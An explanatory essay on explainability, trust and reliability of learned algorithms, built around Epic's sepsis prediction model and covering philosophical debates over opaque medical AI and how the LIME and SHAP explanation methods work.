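# Explainability, trust and the long-run reliability of learned algorithms

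## What do explanation, trust and reliability mean for a learned algorithm?

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence try to give people an understandable account of how an AI system arrives at its outputs. Reliability engineers, whose field is older, estimate how long and how consistently a product will do its job. Both fields bear on the common advice that people can trust an AI system once its outputs come with explanations. Judging that advice requires keeping explanation, trust and reliability distinct, because they concern different things and call for different evidence.

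Many American hospitals, for example, use a program from the health-records company Epic that scores adult patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score every fifteen minutes. Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that damages the organs and often kills, and early treatment saves lives. According to Epic's own count, reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), 731 hospitals were using the second version of the program in August 2025, and more than a hundred organisations were still using the first.

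Suppose a patient's score jumps from 6 to 40 overnight. The doctor on duty may want to know why it rose, and she has to decide whether to rely on it, perhaps by ordering blood cultures and starting antibiotics. The hospital's managers would like to know how often the program will be wrong over the next five years. A list of the measurements that pushed the score up covers one patient on one night, while the five-year error rate covers many patients, most of whom have not yet fallen ill. The doctor's decision draws on both, and on what she sees at the bedside.

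### Learned algorithms and their explanations

A learned algorithm is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting to data, not from rules that people wrote by hand. Older medical software often used hand-written rules. MYCIN, a research prototype of the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list the rules behind a diagnosis. The second version of Epic's sepsis program is a learned algorithm. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested it at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Epic fixed the model's general form, inputs and training settings, and the hospital group then fitted it to about 250,000 of its own patient visits from early 2023. The fitted model is a collection of decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no tests on things like temperature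 or a laboratory value, and it adds up the trees' outputs.

The source code contains instructions for walking down decision trees and adding numbers, and much the same instructions could predict house prices. The cut-points and values that training put into the trees make it a sepsis model. Wong and colleagues studied the program at four health systems, each with its own fitted copy, and looked for the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Part of the gap probably comes from the patients, since sepsis that begins during a hospital stay is harder to predict than sepsis that people arrive with, and Michigan had a smaller share of cases starting in the emergency department. Nobody could have worked out the two scores from Epic's design alone.

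An explanation is an account, given to a person, of why a system produced an output or how it works in general. Some models are small enough to serve as their own explanation. The first version of the sepsis program was of this type, a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the estimated probability of sepsis, the x's are the patient's measurements and the b's are fixed weights from training. Anyone who has the weights can see that raising x₁ by one unit moves the left-hand side by b₁, whatever the other measurements are. (Having the weights is a separate matter. The model was proprietary.)

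The second version has no such list. The effect of a fast heart rate depends on which branches the other measurements select in each of many trees. People who want an explanation have to get it from a second procedure, run after training, and researchers call the result a post-hoc explanation. Some of these procedures estimate how much each input contributed to a score, and others fit a simple model that imitates the complicated one around a single case. Language models can also generate a written account of their reasoning. In all of these cases, the explanation is separate from the process that produced the output, so it may not match that process. Faithfulness is the degree to which the two match, and it is hardly an issue for a regression that people can read directly.

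Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output. For example, a patient's score rose because her blood pressure fell and her lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, doubled. A global explanation covers the whole model, for instance by ranking the inputs that matter most across all patients. Inferring one from the other is risky, because a recent operation might be the largest factor in one patient's score but have little weight in an average over 200,000 visits.

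### Trust, trustworthiness and appropriate reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system without checking each output. Definitions vary by discipline, but according to *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), they share the idea that trusting involves accepting some vulnerability. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard engineering reference, defines trust as "accepted dependence" and gauges it by how little the user has done to cope with the system's failures. By that measure, a hospital that drops its nurses' routine sepsis checks after installing the program trusts it a great deal, even if staff say otherwise in a survey. Users may also accept dependence unwillingly because they have no alternative.

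A system's trustworthiness consists of the properties that would justify trusting it, whether or not anyone does. Which properties count is unsettled. Avižienis and colleagues treated trustworthiness as essentially equivalent to dependability, which in their usage includes reliability and several related properties. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) start from the European Union's AI Act and reach a broader definition. They consider a system trustworthy in a given setting if it continues to function correctly there, judged by requirements that include human oversight, data governance and transparency as well as accuracy and robustness. By this definition, a very reliable program could still fail to be trustworthy, for example because nobody is in a position to overrule it.

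The distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour goes back to the researchers Lee and See, and it has some experimental support. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it. Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Accepting bad advice is over-reliance, and rejecting good advice is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance and found no agreed method.

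A person can score well without using any judgement. If a system is right nine times in ten, a person who always agrees with it is also right nine times in ten, but over-relies on it whenever its advice is bad. Always rejecting the advice can also score well. Dutta and colleagues found that, at an alert threshold of 9, a sepsis alert program flagged 82% of sepsis cases, but only about 11% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis. A doctor who dismissed every alert would be right in about 89% of those decisions, but would ignore every septic patient the program had caught. The sensible way to rely on such an alert is to examine the patient, and any tally of good and bad decisions has to give a missed infection far more weight than an unnecessary examination.

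### Reliability and the reliability triangle

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function for a stated period under stated conditions. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, single out the time dimension as what separates it from neighbouring ideas such as robustness. If T is the time of the first failure and c stands for the operating conditions, then

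R(t) = P(T > t | c)

If each use of a system fails independently with the same probability p, the chance of getting through n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails on average once in a thousand uses has a 99.9% chance of getting through the next use, but only about a 37% chance of getting through the next thousand. Real failures are rarely independent and p rarely stays constant, but the calculation shows how a system that is very reliable on each use can still be likely to fail over a long run.

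Hong and colleagues suggest measuring reliability over the number of calls to an algorithm, or miles for a self-driving car, instead of calendar time. The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed how often test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars did so 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Waymo's rate per thousand miles was 0.083 and Zoox's was 0.593, about seven times as high.

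Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, specified operating conditions and documented evidence. They draw these as the corners of a "reliability triangle". The sepsis program shows why each requirement matters.

Hospitals have several official definitions of sepsis, written for different purposes. Dutta and colleagues scored the same model on the same 198,494 visits under three of them. The last column of the table gives the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen visit with sepsis above a randomly chosen visit without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

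| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A patient counted as a missed case under one definition may not count as a case under another. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a service failure, any departure from correct service, from a dependability failure, when service failures become too frequent or too severe. No one expects a sepsis score to be free of errors, so the probability of five years without a miss is practically zero and not worth estimating. A useful definition of failure would set a minimum, for example that the program must catch at least 60% of cases every month.

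The operating conditions matter just as much. In the same study, the AUROC for sepsis within the next eight hours, under the Sepsis-3 definition, was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the program's first version produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. That range reflects several differences between the tests. The lowest figure, which is worse than guessing, came from a test that counted only the scores from before treatment began. A hospital that is quoted an AUROC of 0.83 needs to know which patients were tested, how sepsis was defined and when the scores were taken.

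Pan and colleagues hold that evidence stays valid only while the conditions behind it remain materially unchanged. One version's record therefore does not automatically apply to the next. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that the same input can yield a different output after an update, so doctors' experience may be with a model that is no longer running.

### Where reliability sits within dependability

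Avižienis and colleagues treat reliability as one of several properties that make up dependability, a computer system's ability to deliver service that "can justifiably be trusted". Reliability means continuity of correct service, and availability means readiness to provide it. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered the system, and maintainability is the ease of repairing and modifying it.

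A system can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. The second version of the sepsis program gives no dependable score in the first hour of a visit until a blood count comes back. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour, before any usable score existed. Studies that measure only the quality of the scores leave out this gap in availability. Wong and colleagues, for example, had to exclude those patients. The properties can also conflict. A program that shuts itself off when its inputs look strange may be safer as a result, but it is less available.

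The taxonomy also distinguishes between a service that fails because the system departs from its specification and one that fails because the specification did not properly describe the intended function. Hand-written software usually has a specification to check against. The sepsis program's nearest equivalent is its training label, Sepsis-3, which is meant to pick out suspected infections with a poor prognosis. That is slightly different from identifying true sepsis, so the model could reproduce the label perfectly and still not do what the doctor needs.

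### Accuracy at one date

Developers usually report how well a model does on a test set, a batch of examples held back from training. This figure is limited as evidence of reliability because it is an average and because it covers only one batch from one period.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that accuracy cannot distinguish a system that always fails on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. For example, two systems could both be 90% accurate on ten tasks. The first always fails the same task and never fails the others, while the second has a 10% chance of failing on any attempt at any task. On each of the nine tasks it can do, the first system will succeed in all ten of ten attempts, but the second has only a 35% chance of doing so on any task. A user can learn which task not to give the first system, but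 can't avoid the second system's failures this way because they are random.

The harder limitation is that the test at Mass General Brigham covered only 24 weeks. It was a good test by the usual standards. The model trained on visits from early 2023, and the researchers scored it in real time on visits from 17 March to 31 August 2024, checking each week for decline and finding none. But 24 weeks is about a tenth of five years, and the test included no winter, when respiratory infections fill hospitals. Staff did not see the scores, so the test could not show what happens once doctors start treating patients differently because of them. The authorities responsible for one of the three sepsis definitions are also considering a revision, which would change what counts as a correct answer. Changes over time in the inputs, or in their relation to the correct answers, are called drift. The AUROC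 of 0.89 from the summer of 2024 is equally compatible with the model performing well for five years and with its performance declining steeply in the third.

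## Why is explainability proposed as a basis for trust?

A summer of good test results shows a hospital how often the sepsis program was right, but not why it gave any particular score. Many philosophers, doctors and computer scientists believe that a good record cannot justify trusting a system unless somebody can also explain its outputs. They call a system explainable or interpretable when people can do this, and opaque, or a black box, when they cannot. Their arguments rest on different premises, so if one fails, the others may still hold.

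### Experts who can give reasons

The oldest argument predates learned algorithms. In 1983 William Swartout, who worked on programs that apply hand-written medical rules, compared such a program to a consultant a physician calls in. The physician may ask whether the consultant considered some factor, and expects an answer based on sound medical principles. The philosopher Alex John London quotes Swartout's conclusion that a consultant program must "explain what it is doing and justify why it is doing it". The argument rests on the assumptions that people trust experts partly because experts can justify their advice, and that a program giving expert advice has to meet the same standard.

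Structural engineering is a good example. An engineer can say what load a beam will carry and which features of the site forced a design choice. Outsiders can use her explanation to judge the design and to hold her responsible for mistakes she could have avoided.

Swartout asked for more than most explanations of learned algorithms provide. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a reasoner reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. A list of inputs might show that low blood pressure raised a patient's sepsis score. This describes the calculation, but the doctor needs her own medical knowledge to see why low blood pressure is a good reason to suspect sepsis. Even a perfectly faithful explanation therefore meets only the first half of what Swartout asked for.

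### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A learned algorithm can score well by using a feature that only happens to accompany the right answer in its training data. If the test data come from the same source, the coincidence holds there too and the test doesn't reveal the problem. The coincidence may not hold on the road or in another hospital. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) cites such "Clever Hans" predictions as one reason to stay interested in what an algorithm is doing. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner's posture. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway.

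The standard medical example is a neural network for predicting the risk of death from pneumonia, which Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 and Durán (2025) discusses in *Beyond transparency*. The network rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true of the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to admit would have sent home some of the people in most danger. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

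This argument for explainability is the most closely connected to long-run reliability, because a coincidence in the data tends to stop holding when conditions change. But the argument works only if the explanation is faithful and the person reading it can recognise a bad reason. Caruana's group could recognise one because doctors already knew how hospitals treat asthma. If no one had yet understood a misleading pattern, it would look like any other input.

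### Grounds to object, and someone to answer

Other arguments, several of which Buijsman brings together, start from the people a decision affects. Vredenburgh derives a right to explanations from what she calls informed self-advocacy: people need to know how a system of rules works in order to pursue their goals within it and to seek a remedy when it treats them wrongly. Vaassen appeals to people's ability to shape their own lives, and Chan to the respect doctors owe to patients' dignity and autonomy.

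Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe a classifier that put Mr X, a 23-year-old man from Vietnam, in the low-income group although he had $14,000 in capital gains. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 were in that group. A procedure that measures each input's influence traced the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, and not to his ethnicity or country of origin. If a bank had refused him a loan on this basis, he would know from this explanation which factors to dispute. Without it, he might have complained about the wrong ones.

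People can make some complaints without an explanation of the model. Buijsman notes that a person can correct a wrong date of birth if he can see the data. Seeing the data is not enough to contest the reasoning, because two people can agree on all the facts and disagree about what follows from them. Some philosophers, including Buijsman, propose that developers publish a system's goals, how they turned those goals into a specification, and how well the system meets them. Buijsman thinks this gives people grounds to protest against a system as a whole, but not to challenge what it did in their own case.

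Opaque programs can also make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake. A doctor who followed such a program may blame the program, and its developers may be unable to say why it produced that output. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, though some deny that responsibility ever disappears. The program itself cannot take responsibility. According to Durán and Pozzi, many accounts define trust as reliance plus an "extra factor" such as goodwill or commitment. A friend who gives away a secret betrays us, while a car that fails to start only disappoints us. If those accounts are right, no explanation can make a program a proper object of trust, but an explanation could still help the person who accepts responsibility to answer honestly for a mistake.

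### Models that people can read from the start

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin drew the more radical conclusion that developers should build models that people can read directly. As Hatherley and colleagues present her position, a post-hoc explanation only approximates the model and often leaves most of it out, so it gives people an explanation to doubt as well as a model.

The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. The US defence research agency DARPA asserted an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability when it announced its explainable-AI programme in 2016. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, particularly where the data are structured and the inputs mean something to people, as in many medical records. She adds that developers who can read a model notice problems in their data and fix them in the next round, so readability may raise accuracy.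 For high-stakes decisions, she proposes that nobody should use a black-box model without first showing that no readable model does as well.

Several studies that Buijsman cites give her view some support, because they looked for a clear inverse relation between explainability and accuracy and did not find one. These results undermine the trade-off as a general law, but they don't guarantee that any particular task has a readable model that performs as well as an opaque one. Models also become harder to read as they grow. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, note that a decision tree with a thousand nodes is arguably no easier to interpret than other kinds of model.

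Hatherley and colleagues defend interpretable medical AI even assuming it is somewhat less accurate. They cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted a program only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would examine themselves. One said that "it doesn't have to be very accurate". Doctors may also refuse to use a system they cannot understand, in which case its accuracy helps nobody. This gives designers a reason to favour interpretable systems even if the doctors' preference is just a prejudice.

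They also argue that the preference may be justified. A more accurate diagnosis improves a patient's health only if somebody acts on it properly, and people tend to reject algorithms they perceive as opaque, even after watching them perform well. A less accurate but readable system could therefore leave patients healthier. This is plausible, but Hatherley and colleagues offer it only as a possibility, and say that in many cases nobody can know beforehand which system will do more good. Finding out would take trials that follow patients, and a good result in such a trial would be a reason to use a system whether or not anyone could read it.

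### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

London replied to Swartout in 2019 that medicine is much less like engineering than the argument assumes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Engineers can rely on their explanations because they know almost all the relevant causes. Medical theory is less complete, and trusting it has sometimes hurt people. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy for breast cancer because, in theory, removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer coming back. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, even though their developers usually had a theory of why they should work.

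Doctors' judgement is not very transparent either. Hatherley and colleagues quote Zerilli and colleagues, who observe that people are often mistaken about their real motives and invent reasons afterwards. If patients accept opaque judgement from a doctor, it seems odd to refuse it from a program with a better record.

London concludes that, where knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing has to serve the purpose that explanation serves in engineering. Choosing the less accurate of two models means more missed diagnoses and more unnecessary tests. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of a benefit that makes up for these harms. Some members of the public seem to share his priorities. In a study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, citizens' juries put less value on interpretability in healthcare than in other settings.

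He also reads the asthma case differently. The network correctly predicted who would die given the usual care, and hospitals would go wrong only if they used it to predict who would die without that care. A readable model may even encourage this mistake, because people who see a plausible association are tempted to treat it as a cause. London wants regulators to restrict each system to the decisions for which tests have shown it to be accurate. He also wants trials comparing each system with current practice before it is used, and repeated audits as clinical conditions change.

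A similar answer is available for worries about discrimination. In Buijsman's summary, Krishnan argues that people can detect bias by comparing a system's results across groups, and can correct it without understanding the model.

London argues convincingly that people can be justified in relying on something they cannot explain. His case against using explanations to find faults is less convincing. In the asthma case, somebody first had to notice that the network's predictions did not answer the hospital's question, and that kind of mismatch is easier to notice in a model that people can read. The comparison with drugs is also weak over long periods. Aspirin does not change, so an old trial of it remains informative, whereas a sepsis program's patients, inputs and software version can all change within a year or two. London's demand for repeated audits takes account of this, but it also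 implies that aspirin's long record is no guide to how long a learned algorithm's record will remain informative.

### Computational reliabilism

The most developed alternative to explanation draws on reliabilism, a philosophical theory of knowledge. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can say how the process works. Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in 2018, calling it computational reliabilism. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) extended it to medical AI.

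According to the 2025 version of computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one that gives true outputs most of the time and that people have specified, coded and maintained with the help of "reliability indicators", which are methods, practices and kinds of expertise outside the algorithm. He compares these indicators to the grounds for trusting a microscope. Its makers used the laws of optics to build and calibrate it, its users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can accept or reject the users' reports.

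Durán and Pozzi describe a regress that is one motive for looking outside the algorithm for reasons to trust it. If a second program explains the first, people need a reason to believe the second, and a third program would raise the same question. The chain has to stop at a program that people accept on other grounds, and one may then wonder why similar grounds could not have supported the original algorithm. The regress is a real problem for post-hoc explanations, but not for Rudin's readable models, which need no second program.

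Durán sorts the indicators into three types.

**Technical performance** covers accuracy and error rates, data handling, the past success of a technique, and validation, for example by comparing a predicted course of disease with the records of similar past patients. Durán's example of failure is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to protect patients from software faults.

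**Computer-based scientific practice** concerns whether the algorithm connects with established knowledge and whether the right experts helped to build it. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals, and reported an AUROC of 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was more than an accident of fitting. Durán still argues that no one could be justified in believing its outputs, because nothing in the study of crime supports judging criminality from facial features alone.

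An algorithm's reliability is socially constructed when scientists and other affected communities debate the algorithm and its outputs, test them and try to replicate them. In 2020 researchers used BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system built around known relations between diseases, genes and drugs, to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists objected that the drug could weaken defences against viruses, especially in patients whose immune systems were already impaired. The first group largely accepted this objection, and the exchange clarified which patients the recommendation applied to.

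On this view, good technical performance is necessary but not sufficient, as the face classifier shows. That example is easier than most because the network's only input was faces, so it was obvious that it used facial features. When a model takes in hundreds of measurements, people have to find out which ones it relies on before they can judge whether those are medically sensible, and this is the purpose of explanations. Durán acknowledges in a footnote that a defender of post-hoc explanations could argue along these lines. Explanations may therefore belong among the indicators, as one kind of evidence among many.

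Durán and Pozzi raise two further difficulties. First, a generally accurate cancer program may tell a patient with a tumour that she is healthy. The program still counts as reliable under the definition, but it is unclear whether her doctors may go on relying on it as before. Second, assessors rarely have all the relevant indicators, so the few they have can influence the verdict too much, a problem Durán and Pozzi call "the tyranny of the few". Durán also leaves open how to rank conflicting indicators.

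The definition is loose for judging a system's future, because "true most of the time" specifies no period, operating conditions or numerical standard. Durán recognises that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' judgement in South Korea and Denmark. He also treats all such justification as provisional. Someone who accepts his theory can therefore have good reason to believe an algorithm's outputs today but no estimate of how it will perform in five years.

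Durán and Jongsma (2021) report in *Response to our reviewers* that several commentators on the 2021 article shared worries about whether computational reliabilism is a real alternative to transparency, whether it is enough to establish trust, and what remains of the physician's responsibilities. Durán and Jongsma had already conceded part of this, since they regard justified belief in a result as necessary but not sufficient for a doctor to act on it. An accurate prognosis, for instance, does not settle whether a patient would want the treatment.

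### Whose trust an explanation can support

Ferrario and Loi also use the reliabilist framework, and ask when an explanation could warrant trust. They too take trust to mean relying on something with little or no checking. An explanation would then support a doctor's trust in a program only if it gave her good reason to believe the program is trustworthy and that belief led her to check it less.

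They find both conditions implausible. The inputs behind one score don't show how often the program errs, and researchers can measure that error rate without any explanation. Reading explanations is also a way of checking the program. A doctor who studies one before each decision is monitoring the program, which may be wise but is the opposite of trusting it.

A patient might object that she would have more confidence in a program if she learned that its developers had used explanations to find and remove faults. Ferrario and Loi reply that this work may well have improved the program, but that the new version would have to be tested to find out. They think it would be unjustified to rate an explainable model with a few limited tests above an opaque one that had succeeded on many more, and more varied, cases.

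Ferrario and Loi give a different answer when a patient is trusting the doctor and the program together. They imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with a program about a skin lesion. The program is on average more accurate than doctors of similar experience, so the dermatologist hesitates to overrule it. An explanation then shows that the parts of the image that most influenced the program's output lie far from the lesion. The dermatologist concludes that those parts are very unlikely to have anything to do with the disease, and keeps to the original diagnosis. The program is no more accurate than before, but the pair may have avoided an error. Patients can have reason to trust such a pair because the doctor does not fully trust the program. Ferrario and Loi add that there is hardly any test data on particular doctors working with particular programs, and that patients would seldom see it,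 so explainability can serve as a rough sign of the pair's reliability.

Its value as a sign depends on whether doctors can tell the program's good reasons from its bad ones. Ferrario and Loi leave that question to experiments. Buijsman reports that such experiments, using current methods, have mostly found little or no improvement in people's decisions. The skin example is also a favourable case, because highlighted areas far from the lesion are an obvious warning. Highlights on the lesion itself would not resolve the disagreement. Hatherley and colleagues similarly argue that marking a relevant-looking region on a breast scan gives a doctor who disagrees little reason to change her mind.

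### Consistency as a precondition

Schuster and Boge doubt that testing can establish as much as reliabilists think it can. They accept that extensive testing makes it somewhat less important to understand how a system works, but they see no clear way to judge when the tests are numerous and varied enough. They are concerned with deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Changes to an image too small for people to see can drastically alter such a network's output, and an ordinary test set might never include such changes.

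From this they reason that trustworthy deep learning requires explanations, and that the explanations must themselves be trustworthy. No one has an answer key for the correct explanation of a large network. What people can check is consistency, and Schuster and Boge set two requirements for it. The more basic one applies to a single explanation method. Let z₁ and z₂ be two cases, each an input together with the model's output, and let E(z) be the method's explanation of a case. With D for the distance between cases and d for the distance between explanations, the method should satisfy

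if D(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(E(z₁), E(z₂)) < δ

if D(z₁, z₂) > ε′, then d(E(z₁), E(z₂)) > δ′

where the four thresholds depend on the context. Two patients with nearly the same measurements and scores should get nearly the same explanation, and two very different patients should normally get different ones. The second condition matters because a method that gave everybody the same explanation would pass the first one perfectly. Schuster and Boge permit exceptions, since different cases do sometimes have the same explanation.

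The other requirement is that different methods with the same aim should agree when applied to the same case, but not when applied to different cases. The idea comes from experimental science, where a result is more credible if several instruments with different weaknesses all produce it.

Schuster and Boge cite studies in which popular methods fail one or other of these requirements. They also acknowledge that consistency does not ensure correctness, and that nobody has yet measured how well meeting the requirements correlates with being correct. The proposal is useful for filtering out bad explanations. But it works as an argument against reliabilism only if trustworthy deep learning needs explanations, which a reliabilist would deny. The support for that premise is that it is hard to know when testing is enough. This is a real difficulty, but consistent explanations would not obviously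 remove it, since they too might cover only the cases that somebody thought to examine.

### Knowledge, and what people are owed

Evidence could in principle settle much of this dispute. Researchers can test whether readable models are less accurate, whether explanations reveal faults that tests miss, and whether patients do better under an explainable program or a more accurate opaque one. Buijsman argues that even people who care only about outcomes should take this last comparison seriously, because a program's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it.

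The arguments from self-advocacy and respect apply however low a system's error rate is. Lazar, in Buijsman's summary, holds that AI systems give some people power over others, and that this power needs explanation to be legitimate even when its results could not be better. Meyerson and Mackenzie similarly argue that a defendant should have the chance to speak in court even if the judges would reach the right verdict without hearing her. Meeting these demands is not evidence that a system is accurate, since a hospital could give every patient a clear and honest explanation while its program got worse each year.

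London and Vredenburgh therefore disagree less than they seem to, because he is mainly concerned with what makes reliance safe, and she with what people may demand from those who make decisions about them. London does discuss accountability, but thinks that restricting systems to properly tested uses would secure it. Their positions conflict when nobody can explain the most accurate system available. Someone then has to decide how many missed diagnoses to accept in exchange for an explanation, a tradeoff that further testing cannot resolve.

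Buijsman proposes a way to avoid the choice in many cases. He argues that people are owed an explanation of the decision, and that the decision need not be the program's output. He would use opaque systems in supporting roles and avoid systems that in effect decide while a human checks the result. For example, a doctor might examine a patient because her sepsis score jumped, find her feverish and confused, and order blood cultures. The doctor can explain the order by those symptoms, without mentioning the score. The arrangement works less well for a patient whose score stayed low and whom nobody examined, because the low score is the only reason anyone could give her.

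## Do explanations describe what the model actually does?

If a patient is left unexamined and the only reason anyone can give is her low sepsis score, an explanation of that score is of little use to her unless it accurately describes how the score was calculated. LIME and SHAP are two of the most widely used post-hoc methods for producing such explanations, and understanding their results requires knowing roughly how they work.

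### How LIME fits a simple local model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. They reasoned that a complicated model may behave simply close to any one case, much as a curve looks straight under enough magnification. LIME never looks inside the model and only needs to be able to run it on new inputs. To explain why a program sorted a message under a certain topic, it goes through these steps:

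1. List the words in the message, and give each a 1 for "present". Changing a 1 to a 0 means deleting that word.
2. Make thousands of copies of the message with random words deleted.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original message.
5. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, using at most K words and counting the close copies most.

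The weights of the fitted model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), with L = Σ πₓ(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]²

Here f is the original model, z is an altered copy and z′ is its list of ones and zeros. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) falls as the distance D between the copy and the original x grows. L measures how badly the simple model matches f near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The user chooses σ, which sets how wide the region around x is. Using 5,000 copies to explain one prediction of a thousand-tree model took less than three seconds on a laptop.

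Schuster and Boge describe a general trade-off between how faithful an explanation is and how easy it is to understand, since the most faithful explanation of a network would be a complete description of it, which nobody could take in. Ribeiro and colleagues accepted this and aimed only for explanations that are faithful near a single case. Even that can be impossible. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of image regions will explain the label, because the tone is everywhere in the picture. And if the model's behaviour is strongly nonlinear even close to the case, no linear model will approximate it well.

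Because the copies are random, two runs on the same case can also produce different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to this noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputed this and listed the sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### How SHAP divides the credit

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method, SHAP, from game theory. Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide a team's winnings fairly when each member's contribution depends on who else is playing. SHAP treats the features, such as heart rate and temperature, as the team and the model's output as the winnings.

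Let M be the number of features, and let v(S) be the output one would expect from knowing only the features in a set S. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. The first is the proportion of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. So φᵢ is the average change that feature i makes when the features arrive one at a time in random order.

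The values have three attractive properties. Their sum, plus the model's expected output before any feature is known, equals the model's output exactly. A missing feature gets a value of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, that feature's value does not fall. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive way of assigning contributions to features has all three properties. Their proof does not establish what a person can conclude from the values.

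In practice, SHAP takes two shortcuts. First, twenty features form about a million sets, so most versions estimate the Shapley values from a sample of sets. One version, Kernel SHAP, runs LIME's regression with different weights, chosen so that the fitted coefficients are Shapley values. Second, most models cannot handle missing values, so SHAP fills in absent features from a baseline, often other patients' records, and commonly assumes that features vary independently. Combining one patient's systolic blood pressure with another's diastolic can create an impossible patient, and the explanation then depends partly on how the model scores that patient.

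### Two models with the same explanation

Even exact Shapley values don't tell us much of what a model does. For example, suppose two models each take two inputs that are either 0 or 1. Model A outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and model B outputs their average.

| Inputs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the input is (1, 1) and absent inputs are set to a baseline of 0. In model A, the first input added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Each input comes second in half the orderings, so each gets 0.5. In model B, each input contributes 0.5 in either order, so each also gets 0.5. The explanations for the two models are identical, and both are correct Shapley values.

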